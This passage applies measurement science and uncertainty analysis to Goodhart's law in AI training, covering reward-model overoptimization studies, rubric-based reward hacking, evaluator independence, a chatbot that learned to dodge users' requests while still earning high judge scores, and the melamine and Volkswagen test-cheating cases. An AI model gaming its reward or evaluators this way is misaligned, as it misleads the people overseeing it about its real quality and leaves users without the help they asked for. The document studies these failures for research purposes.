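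| Approach in VIM3 | Corresponding definition | A Goodhart failure occurs when the proxy rises and... |
|---|---|---|
| One true value, unknown | Single-objective | the one true objective falls |
| A set of true values | Every-reading | the objective falls under every admissible way of completing its definition |
| No true value, only compatible results | Reference | the reference evaluator's verdicts don't bear out the rise, beyond their joint uncertainty |

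The reference definition is the loosest of these translations. A proxy and a reference often have different scales, so we can't subtract one from the other the way metrologists do when they test compatibility. Checking whether the two move in the same direction is usually safer.

### Scoring an example

Suppose a company trains a chatbot to answer medical questions. The proxy is a score out of 100 from an automatic judge, and the reference is a panel of doctors who score a sample of the answers. After mild training, the proxy rises from 60 to 85 and the panel's score falls from 58 to 54. Each score has a standard uncertainty of 2.

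If the errors in the scores are independent, the standard uncertainty of a change is √(2² + 2²), or 2.8. The proxy's rise of 25 is nearly nine times that, so it is clearly real. The panel's fall of 4 is 1.4 standard uncertainties, below the conventional threshold of 2, so the company hasn't shown that the answers got worse, and the verdict is "undecided".

A result that leaves undecided whether the score fell can still be good evidence that it didn't rise enough. With a coverage factor of 2, the panel's score changed by −4 ± 5.7, so it could have fallen by as much as 9.7 or risen by as much as 1.7. If the company had decided beforehand that the training was worthwhile only for a rise of at least 5, it now has good evidence that the training fell short. To test whether the objective has merely stopped improving, someone has to specify how much improvement would have counted.

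The company could also ask the doctors to grade answers to the same questions before and after training, so that an unusually hard set of questions would lower both scores. If the errors in the two scores had a correlation of 0.75, the standard uncertainty of the change would be 1.4. The same fall of 4 points would then be 2.8 standard uncertainties, enough to show a failure. A panel that always gave 5 points too many would not affect the comparison, because the company, unlike the two laboratories with the faulty reference mass, only needs to know the direction of the change.

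Now suppose that "a good answer" has three admissible readings, and that the company somehow knows exactly how far each one changed:

| What "a good answer" means | After mild training | After stronger training |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor would endorse it | −4 | −15 |
| It contains everything the patient needs | +1 | −9 |
| The patient can understand and follow it | −6 | −20 |

Under the every-reading definition, the claim that mild training failed is indeterminate, because one reading improved. Stronger training failed on every reading, so the company can conclude that it failed without settling what "good" means. Under the single-objective definition, exactly one row is the true objective, and mild training failed unless that row is the middle one.

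Grading more answers can resolve an undecided verdict, but not an indeterminate one. Real measurements often have both problems. If each change in the table had a standard uncertainty of 2.8, the +1 could easily be a small fall, and mild training might have failed on every reading. The result for stronger training is more secure, since even the smallest fall, 9 points, is 3.2 times the standard uncertainty.

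### A gold reward model in place of people

Developers often train chatbots with human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they would prefer. The developer then optimises the chatbot for the reward model's score, which is the proxy. Checking whether people still like the results takes many more human comparisons, which are expensive.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense by replacing the people with a "gold-standard" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). For each of 100,000 pairs of answers, they marked the one with the higher gold score as better. They used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller reward models as proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised against each proxy and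 recorded how the gold score changed.

They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the language model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. To measure how far either method had moved the answers from the original model's, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Its unit here is the nat. If d is the square root of that divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score R:

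best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R starts at zero, α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly further optimisation erodes it. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score under best-of-n rises to 1.25 at d = 2.5, returns to zero at d = 5 and is negative after that. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so developers could optimise further against them before the gold score fell.

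Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and then tested it up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. This test is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data they used to choose it.

The decline also rules out the explanation in Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model, where the proxy is only the gold score plus noise. In that model, selecting answers with a high proxy score would still raise the gold score on average. If the gold score and the noise had equal variances, the gold score would rise by half as much as the proxy score. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data, where its predictions were poor. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after added length stops improving the answers.

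The experiment is a clear example of the reference definition. The gold model outranks the proxies because the researchers stipulated that its scores were the ground truth and trained the proxies to imitate them. The gold score resembles a procedure-defined measurand such as a hardness number, though the paper doesn't make that comparison. Because of the stipulation, the experiment can't detect any difference between the gold score and what people want, which Gao and colleagues name as their main limitation. OpenAI makes a similar assumption in a post about measuring Goodhart's law, setting aside the fact that even human preferences "can fail to measure what we really care about". In tasks such as summarisation, OpenAI could typically reach about 10 nats with reinforcement learning before the true objective started to fall.

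### Later experiments with stronger references

Researchers have since repeated the design with larger models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain in gold score grows roughly as:

√min(log M, K)

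M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once data is the limit, more data helps only slowly. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only about a quarter. The formula also suggests that K should grow with log M, because optimising further than the data supports risks exploiting the proxy's mistakes. However, the gold model still stands in for people. According to Aouad and colleagues, the rise and fall also appears in Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, which studies methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

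Other researchers use a reference that didn't train the proxy, so they can't appeal to Gao's stipulation. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) trained language models on medical and scientific questions. A cheap judge, GPT-4o-mini, supplied the reward by checking each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria. Every 20 training steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, graded answers to a separate set of questions. On the medical questions, both scores rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2%. The stronger judge's score averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the cheap judge's score climbed to 72%. On the science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak.

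Yang and colleagues write that the stronger judge "is not ground truth", so they draw conclusions only from the two judges' scores moving in opposite directions, not from the size of the gap between them. A fixed bias would shift a judge's whole curve up or down but couldn't make it bend. They admit that this argument doesn't rule out a judge whose errors change as the trained model changes.

The 3-point decline on the medical questions is also less certain than it looks, because it is measured from the highest of about 30 noisy scores. If 30 checkpoints were equally good and each score had an independent standard uncertainty of 1 point, the highest score would be about 2 points above the average. Two smaller models declined by 3.5 and 4.7 points on the same questions, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The decline on the science questions is far too large to be due to chance.

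*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used a panel of three leading models from different companies as the reference. It measured the share of criteria newly credited to the model by the training judge that all three panel members rejected. With a weak training judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions, while with a stronger one it stayed between 15% and 21%. The panel members also agreed with medical and scientific experts about as well as human graders usually agree with one another. This gives an outsider some reason to trust the panel, though Mahmoud and colleagues don't rule out faults that it shares with the training judges.

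When the panel judged by the rubric, it preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the medical prompts, even with the stronger training judge. When it judged overall quality without the rubric, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The same judges made both comparisons, so differences in their ability can't explain the reversal. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers had improved by 1.07 in completeness but fallen by 0.85 in factual correctness, 1.10 in relevance and 2.91 in conciseness.

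This was a Goodhart failure under the every-reading definition only if "complete" is not an admissible reading of "good". Mahmoud and colleagues call it reward hacking, which is reasonable because few patients would want a more complete answer with more mistakes in it. But someone had to decide what quality means before the measurements could support that conclusion.

### When the reference makes the same mistake

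Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found a case that the reference definition gets wrong. They used scores from a gold judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, to train smaller judges, then used those judges to train chatbots. With judges that gave a score immediately, the chatbots' gold score followed the familiar pattern of rising and then falling. With judges that had learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning before giving a score, the gold score kept rising alongside the proxy score.

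By the reference definition, this looks like a success. But when the researchers read the answers, they found that one chatbot had learned to avoid doing what users asked while still writing text that earned high marks from automatic judges. It did this consistently in the more than 100 examples they inspected. On the creative-writing part of a public benchmark, where GPT-4.1 was the judge, the same chatbot beat a standard commercial model about 90% of the time. This second judge didn't add much independent support, since OpenAI had made both judges.

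The result counts as a failure under the single-objective and every-reading definitions, as long as no sensible reading of "a good answer" includes refusing to write a harmless essay. It counts as a failure under the reference definition only after somebody replaces the gold judge with a human reader.

A defender could reply that metrologists also correct a bad reference by bringing in an independent one. But the natural conclusion then is that the gold judge had been wrong all along, as with the two badly calibrated thermometers. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) names such cases, in which a system is failing but none of its operators' existing measurements distinguishes it from a working one. The idea makes no sense if "failing" just means "getting a lower score from the reference".

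It therefore seems better to treat the reference definition as a standard of evidence for Goodhart failure than as an account of what Goodhart failure is. With this standard, researchers can state the reference, the uncertainty and the threshold before an experiment, other people can repeat the test, and the result can be "undecided". A definition that compares the proxy with an unobservable objective has none of these advantages until somebody adds a way to estimate the objective.

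### What makes one evaluator more reliable than another?

When a proxy score rises and a reference score falls, the scores alone aren't enough to tell which one is wrong. A manager could insist that the proxy judge is right and that the doctors' judgment has become worse. Someone who believes in a true objective can reply that the doctors' verdicts are closer to it, but anyone without that belief has to explain "more reliable" in another way.

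Independence is one candidate, because a second opinion is worth little if it comes with the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The effective number of independent votes is:

n / (1 + (n − 1)φ)

Here n is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, the result is about 2.2. The panel was right on 72.0% of the questions and its best member on 71.8%, so the other eight added almost nothing to accuracy. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, but if the judges had been independent, that would have happened on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

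However, Kohli had to decide which verdicts were errors to calculate φ, and used the majority opinion of 100 people to do so. The judges' agreement alone isn't enough to calculate it, because good judges also agree with one another. Independence doesn't show which evaluators are better either. A coin toss is independent of every judge in the study but would be a poor reference. Independence makes agreement more informative once there is some other reason to think that each judge is competent.

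A better reason to prefer one evaluator is that people know what causes the other's mistakes, as with the German laboratory's X-ray fault. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) compares automatic judges with programs that check what an AI agent actually did. In a simulated customer-service task, the judge reads a transcript and the program inspects the database afterwards. A transcript can end with a polished confirmation even though the booking failed, which can mislead the judge but not the program. A generic judge passed 17.3% of the failed attempts. A judge using a rubric developed from attempts with known outcomes passed 11.5%, a difference of only three cases.

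This explanation needs a fact about whether the booking exists, but not a complete account of good customer service. The same is true when people find fault with a reference. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes an audit of 226,000 answers that an automatic checker had rejected. Of these, 38.5% were correct, and the most common causes of the wrongful rejections were differences in language, formatting or notation. For example, a checker that compares text may reject "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2". Anyone can see why this is a mistake without a theory of what makes an answer good.

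The source of a reference's verdicts also matters. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a code-quality benchmark in which people labelled 15 directories and a model calibrated to human labels labelled the other 39. A judge that matches these labels may be matching the model's labelling patterns more than people's opinions of the code, so the paper recommends describing the result as agreement with reference labels rather than with people.

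The remaining candidate is stability under scrutiny. A reliable evaluator's verdicts should stay the same when irrelevant details change, but should change when somebody points out a real mistake. Gupta and Joshi report a test of this kind on a model that scores the individual steps of an argument. Researchers trained a chatbot to score higher on this model, then rephrased the chatbot's answers, and 43% of the gain disappeared. They could see the problem without a reference evaluator, as long as they accepted that rewording an argument doesn't change its logic.

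But an evaluator can also be stable because it doesn't change its verdict when it should. A judge that approves everything passes any test of rewording. Liu and colleagues rewrote their gold judge's instructions several times to warn it about the chatbot's trick, and it still gave high marks. Scrutiny reveals an error only if the evaluator, or someone else, can recognise it.

People can explain much of what "more reliable" means without a single true objective, but they still need some facts about which verdicts are right. They need cases that are clear on every admissible reading of the objective. For example, Gupta and Joshi mention judges that approve a response consisting only of a colon. We can tell that a colon isn't the ideal answer without knowing what the ideal answer is. Such cases work a little like calibration standards, because an evaluator that gets them wrong is faulty whatever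 the objective turns out to be.

They also limit how far a ranking extends. The panel of doctors may be more reliable than the cheap judge about the right dose of a drug, because a wrong dose is bad under any interpretation. Whether the panel is also more reliable about answer length depends on whether the company wants complete or brief answers.

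## Does the precedent hold when the thing measured is optimised?

A calibration certificate describes how an instrument performs on ordinary objects, on the assumption that nobody chose or shaped them to produce a high reading. That assumption held for the steel rod, but it rarely holds for a proxy, because optimising a proxy means choosing or producing whatever scores highest. This difference is the main weakness in the analogy between measurement and Goodhart's law, an analogy that metrologists themselves don't draw.

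### Picking the best of a thousand

Suppose a plant breeder grows 1,000 new varieties of wheat, each in one small plot, and weighs the grain. The varieties' real yields have a standard deviation of 1 unit (say, 100 kg per hectare). Differences in soil and luck add a random error, also with a standard deviation of 1, so the breeder correctly gives each reading a standard uncertainty of 1. Yields and errors are both normally distributed, so for a variety picked at random, the reading ± 2 contains the real yield about 95% of the time.

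But the breeder picks the variety with the highest reading. A reading is the real yield plus the error, so its variance is 1 + 1 = 2 and its standard deviation is 1.41. The highest of 1,000 values from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected winning reading is 3.24 × 1.41, or 4.6 above average. Yield and error contribute equally to the variance, so they contribute equally to the winner's expected lead. Its expected real yield is 2.3 above average, and its expected error is 2.3 standard uncertainties. The interval 4.6 ± 2 doesn't include 2.3. Intervals calculated this way contain the winner's real yield only about a third of the time.

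The breeder's uncertainty budget was correct for a variety picked at random. The choice of variety was also sensible, because a real yield of 2.3 above average is very good and no other variety in the trial is a better bet. So this isn't yet a Goodhart failure, though the breeder would be wrong to promise farmers 4.6.

Sowing the winner again in a fresh plot solves the problem, because the new error is zero on average and the expected second reading is 2.3. But the breeder might not notice that the drop from the first reading is odd. The standard uncertainty of the difference between two readings is 1.41, so a drop of 2.3 is only 1.6 standard uncertainties, and the two results would usually pass the test for metrological compatibility.

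### Correcting the winner with a prior

The breeder can also correct the winning reading without sowing anything. JCGM (2012), in its guidance on deciding whether products meet a specification, uses Bayes's theorem to combine a measurement with what people knew beforehand:

g(η | ηₘ) = C g₀(η) h(ηₘ | η)

Here η is a possible value of the measurand, ηₘ is the measured value, g₀ is the prior (how probable each value was before the measurement) and h is the likelihood. The constant C makes the probabilities add up to 1. The prior often comes from earlier measurements of similar items.

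The breeder knows from experience that real yields have a standard deviation of 1. The prior and the reading are then equally informative, so the best estimate is halfway between the average and the reading. For the winner, this correctly gives 2.3 with a standard uncertainty of 0.71. The breeder doesn't need to know how many varieties were in the trial, because the other 999 readings carry no information about how lucky the winner's plot was.

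An ordinary GUM calculation leaves this step out. JCGM explains that such a calculation assumes the prior information is "so meagre" that the measured value can serve as the best estimate. The inspector who ignored the base rate for rods had the same problem. Selection makes the problem worse because it picks out the readings for which the prior matters most.

A prior can also change which item has the highest estimate. Suppose some of the wheat grew on uneven ground, where the error has a standard deviation of 3. The estimated yield there is only a tenth of the reading, because 1/(1 + 3²) = 0.1. A reading of 6 on the uneven ground then implies a yield of 0.6, while a reading of 3 on the good ground implies 1.5. A breeder who took the highest reading would choose the variety with the lower estimated yield.

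### A fault that a random check misses

Now suppose one variety in a thousand has grain that holds a lot of water, which adds 10 units to its weight but nothing to its real yield. The breeder doesn't know this and doesn't dry the grain before weighing. If the breeder checks the method on 50 random varieties, there is a 95% chance that none of them has the fault. The fault also hardly affects how often the stated intervals contain the real yield for random varieties.

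It has a large effect on the winner. This table gives the expected results for trials of different sizes, first without any wet varieties and then with them:

| Varieties tested | Winning reading | Winner's real yield | Winning reading, with wet varieties | Winner's real yield, with wet varieties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 8.3 | 1.0 |

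A trial of 1,000 varieties has a 63% chance of including at least one wet variety, and a wet variety, if present, nearly always wins. So when the breeder expands the trial from 100 varieties to 1,000, the expected reading doubles while the expected real yield falls from 1.6 to 1.0. This is a Goodhart failure, and random error alone couldn't have produced it.

The prior doesn't help much. If the winning reading is 10, the breeder halves it and reports 5 with a standard uncertainty of 0.71. If the grain is wet, the real yield is zero on average, about seven standard uncertainties lower. The prior was correct about real yields, but the likelihood was wrong because it described how the scale responds to ordinary grain. Sowing the variety again doesn't help either, since the second crop will be just as wet.

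A breeder who knew about wet grain could include it in the likelihood and then treat a reading of 10 as an almost certain sign of water, so the Bayesian method isn't at fault. But this only works if someone has already thought of the problem, and an optimiser tends to find problems that nobody thought of. An optimiser can also create the error instead of only selecting for it. For example, breeders paid by wet weight could deliberately breed for water.

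### Melamine in Chinese milk

Protein is about 16% nitrogen by mass, so food laboratories commonly estimate the protein in a sample by measuring its nitrogen and multiplying by 6.25 (or a slightly different factor for milk). This works well for ordinary milk because nearly all its nitrogen comes from protein.

Melamine, a cheap industrial chemical used in plastics, contains no protein but is 67% nitrogen by mass, according to the International Risk Governance Council's case study *Emerging food safety risks* (2010). Each gram therefore adds 0.67 × 6.25, or about 4.2 g, of apparent protein. Suppose a collecting station adds 100 ml of water to a litre of milk containing 30 g of protein. The milk now has only 27.3 g per litre and might fail the test. To bring the 1.1 litres back to 30 g per litre, the station needs 3 g of apparent protein, which it can get from about 0.7 g of melamine.

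People at milk-collecting stations in China did this on a large scale. *The Melamine Incident* (Gossner, Schlundt and colleagues, 2009), an account from the World Health Organization, reports that by 1 December 2008 the health ministry had counted 294,000 affected infants and young children, of whom 51,900 had needed hospital treatment and six had died. Melamine forms stones in the urinary tract, and the infants who drank the worst affected brand took in an estimated 40 to 120 times the tolerable daily amount.

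Sick children were the first warning. The companies apparently received complaints about babies with discoloured urine as early as December 2007, but the public didn't learn of the problem until September 2008, when a newspaper reported 14 infants with kidney stones in Gansu province. Within days the authorities had counted 432 cases, all in infants who had drunk formula from one company, Sanlu. Laboratories then tested for melamine itself and found it in formula from 22 manufacturers. Wu and colleagues tested 111 samples of Sanlu formula for melamine and related chemicals, including some from affected families. Gossner and colleagues describe another set of 40 Sanlu powders, of which 93% contained melamine, with a median of 1,900 mg per kilogram. Unadulterated food generally contains less than 1 mg per kilogram, so these results left little doubt that the formula had been adulterated.

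Whether the protein reading was in error depends on the measurand. If the measurand was the protein in the milk, the reading was wrong, because the laboratory reported 30 g per litre when the milk had 27.3. If the nitrogen method had a standard uncertainty of 0.3 g per litre (an invented figure), the error was nine times that. But food chemists also use the term "crude protein" for nitrogen multiplied by the conversion factor. This is a procedure-defined measurand, like Rockwell hardness, and the reading of 30 g per litre was an accurate measurement of it, because the nitrogen was in the milk.

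A careful operator who wanted to measure real protein could have added an entry to the uncertainty budget for nitrogen from other sources. But the obvious way to estimate that entry was from ordinary milk, where it is small. The estimate would have been correct until somebody had a reason to add nitrogen. Laboratories had a warning the year before, when people put melamine in an ingredient used in American pet food. Anyone who took that case seriously could have started testing milk for melamine before the children fell ill.

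### Volkswagen's diesel cars

American regulators tested a car's emissions on rollers in a laboratory, while a driver followed a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen wrote software that recognised the test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software turned the emission controls fully on during the test and reduced their effectiveness in normal driving. About 590,000 vehicles from the 2009 to 2016 model years had such software. On the road they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs.

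Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the running time of the engine and the air pressure. These inputs "precisely track the parameters of the federal test procedure", according to the official notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. A fixed procedure makes results from different laboratories comparable, but it also allowed Volkswagen to know exactly what its software had to recognise.

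Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, drove three diesel cars around California with a portable instrument connected to the exhaust. Scientific American identifies the cars as a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. The two cars with high emissions had also been through the laboratory test, with these results for NOx in grams per kilometre:

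| | Legal limit | Laboratory test | Average on each road route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle A | 0.043 | 0.022 ± 0.006 | 0.61 to 1.51 |
| Vehicle B | 0.043 | 0.016 ± 0.002 | 0.34 to 0.82 |

The ± figures are one standard deviation of two or three repeated tests. On the road, Vehicle A emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and Vehicle B 5 to 20 times. The third car was near or below the limit except on a hilly route, where it emitted about ten times the limit.

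Thompson and colleagues had checked the portable instrument by running it alongside the laboratory's equipment while Vehicle B went through the standard test. The laboratory's equipment measured 0.018 g/km and the portable instrument 0.015. A disagreement of that size, with the portable instrument reading low, can't explain road emissions twenty or more times higher.

Hills and traffic raise emissions, so road conditions were another possible explanation for the difference between the laboratory and road figures. Those figures were for different measurands, so they could differ without either being wrong. But the cars started their road tests with warm engines, which should have lowered their emissions. In the laboratory, Vehicle B's NOx fell by 92% between the cold start and the next phase, once its exhaust treatment had warmed up.

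Thompson and colleagues suggested causes such as an undersized catalyst or a control strategy that saved on exhaust fluid, and didn't conclude that anybody had cheated. They took the low laboratory figures as further confirmation that the two cars were "operating as intended". This was true in the sense that the cars were designed to emit less in the laboratory test. Their inference was reasonable for a car that passes a test, but it shows how persuasive a good reading can be, even to people who have just measured something very different on the road.

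Their road data led regulators to investigate, and a notice of violation followed in September 2015. Neither the follow-up tests on customers' cars nor the government's surveillance tests had indicated a problem. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion penalty, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty in Connection with Conspiracy* (2017).

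### An accurate reading of an unsuitable measurand

The emissions reading was even less of an error than the protein reading. The milk laboratories reported protein that wasn't there, at least on one understanding of "protein", whereas the emissions laboratory correctly reported how little NOx the car emitted during the test. JCGM counts an item as conforming when the true value of its property is within the permitted range, so if the property is NOx emitted during the test, the cars conformed. They could still be illegal because the law separately prohibited devices that defeat the emission controls.

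A measurement can be accurate even when its measurand is unsuitable, meaning that people can't learn what they want to know from its value. Parents wanted to know whether the formula would nourish a baby, and regulators wanted to know how much cars would pollute the air. Crude protein was a suitable substitute for nourishment, and test emissions for pollution on the road, until people exploited the differences.

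An uncertainty statement covers only the accuracy of the measurement, so the ± 0.002 g/km for Vehicle B gave no warning. More repeats or a better gas analyser would have made the figure more precise and increased confidence in the car's pass result.

The more suitable measurand can easily have the larger uncertainty. On the highway route, Vehicle A emitted 0.41 g/km on one run and 0.81 g/km on the other, which took place in rush-hour traffic while the car was burning soot out of its particle filter. Anyone who compared only the repeatability of the two methods would have preferred the laboratory test. But the road results were so far above the limit that a factor of two didn't change the finding that the car exceeded it.

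In both cases the warning came from a second method with different weaknesses. A direct test for melamine detects adulteration that a nitrogen test could miss, but it misses other nitrogen-rich additives. Detecting contamination only after children fall ill is slow and does terrible harm. The road test was less repeatable than the laboratory test, but Volkswagen hadn't designed its software to pass it. By contrast, the government's surveillance tests had the same weakness as the original test, so their agreement with it did little to confirm its results.

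### Checking a proxy after optimisation

A proxy's uncertainty also has to be evaluated again after optimisation, because its uncertainty on ordinary outputs may be a poor guide to its uncertainty on optimised ones. In the earlier medical example, before the chatbot was trained, the automatic judge scored its answers 2 points higher than the doctors did. After training, the gap was 31 points, which nobody could have predicted from the first comparison.

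Checking optimised outputs can also take less work than checking random ones. In a trial of 1,000 varieties, the wheat breeder could dry the grain of 50 random ones and probably learn nothing, but drying only the winner's grain has a 63% chance of revealing the fault, because choosing the winner already involved searching all 1,000.

Even a perfectly accurate proxy can fail if it leaves something out. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model an AI agent that divides limited effort among several kinds of quality, only some of which the evaluation covers. The agent gives weight λ to the evaluation's rewards and 1 − λ to the designer's priorities. Wang and Huang prove that the agent puts no more effort into the uncovered kinds than the designer would want, and usually less.

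Suppose a chatbot's answers should be complete and correct, with both mattering equally, but the evaluation measures only completeness. Let λ be 0.8 and let each quality equal the square root of the effort spent on it. The designer would split the effort evenly. The agent puts 96% into completeness, which raises it from 0.71 to 0.98, while correctness falls from 0.71 to 0.20. The total drops by about 17%, even though the evaluation measured completeness without error.

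The theorem compares the agent with an ideal agent, so it doesn't show that training made anything worse than before, as a Goodhart failure requires. It also assumes that the designer has a true objective. Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows without limit as agents get more tools, because the number of qualities to check grows faster than anyone can check them. Their theorem doesn't support this, because it shows that a distortion exists but not that it grows as coverage shrinks. In the chatbot example, if the evaluation covered one quality out of a thousand equally important ones, the total would be less than 1% below the ideal, because the agent's effort would mostly follow the designer's priorities.

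Using several evaluators reduces only the errors they don't share. Suppose a company uses AI judges to pick the best of 1,000 answers whose real quality has a standard deviation of 1. Each judge's error has a variance of 1, half of it private to that judge and half common to all of them, perhaps because they all overrate confident writing. With one judge, the winning score is 4.6 and the real quality 2.3, as for the wheat. With very many judges, the private errors average out, and the winning score is 4.0 and the real quality 2.6. The company gets a slightly better answer, but the score is still 1.3 too high. Yet the uncertainty of the judges' average, estimated from the scatter among them, would be almost zero.

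That calculation assumes the company can only select from answers it already has. If training can make answers ever more confident, the shared error can keep growing for as long as the judges reward confidence. Something like this probably happened with the chatbot that avoided its users' requests and still earned high marks from two automatic judges made by the same developer. Agreement between evaluators is good evidence about ordinary outputs if the evaluators seldom make the same mistakes on them. For optimised outputs, even a rare mistake matters if all the evaluators make it, because optimisation will favour the outputs that cause it.

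A second method also loses some of its value once people optimise against it. If dairies know laboratories test for melamine, a dishonest one can look for another source of nitrogen. A week after the Volkswagen notice, EPA announced it would start screening cars for defeat devices. Tests on unpredictable roads are harder to cheat. When software can't recognise a test, the easiest way to pass may be to control emissions all the time. An AI developer who starts training on the doctors' grades will need another check, preferably one the AI can pass only by giving patients good advice.
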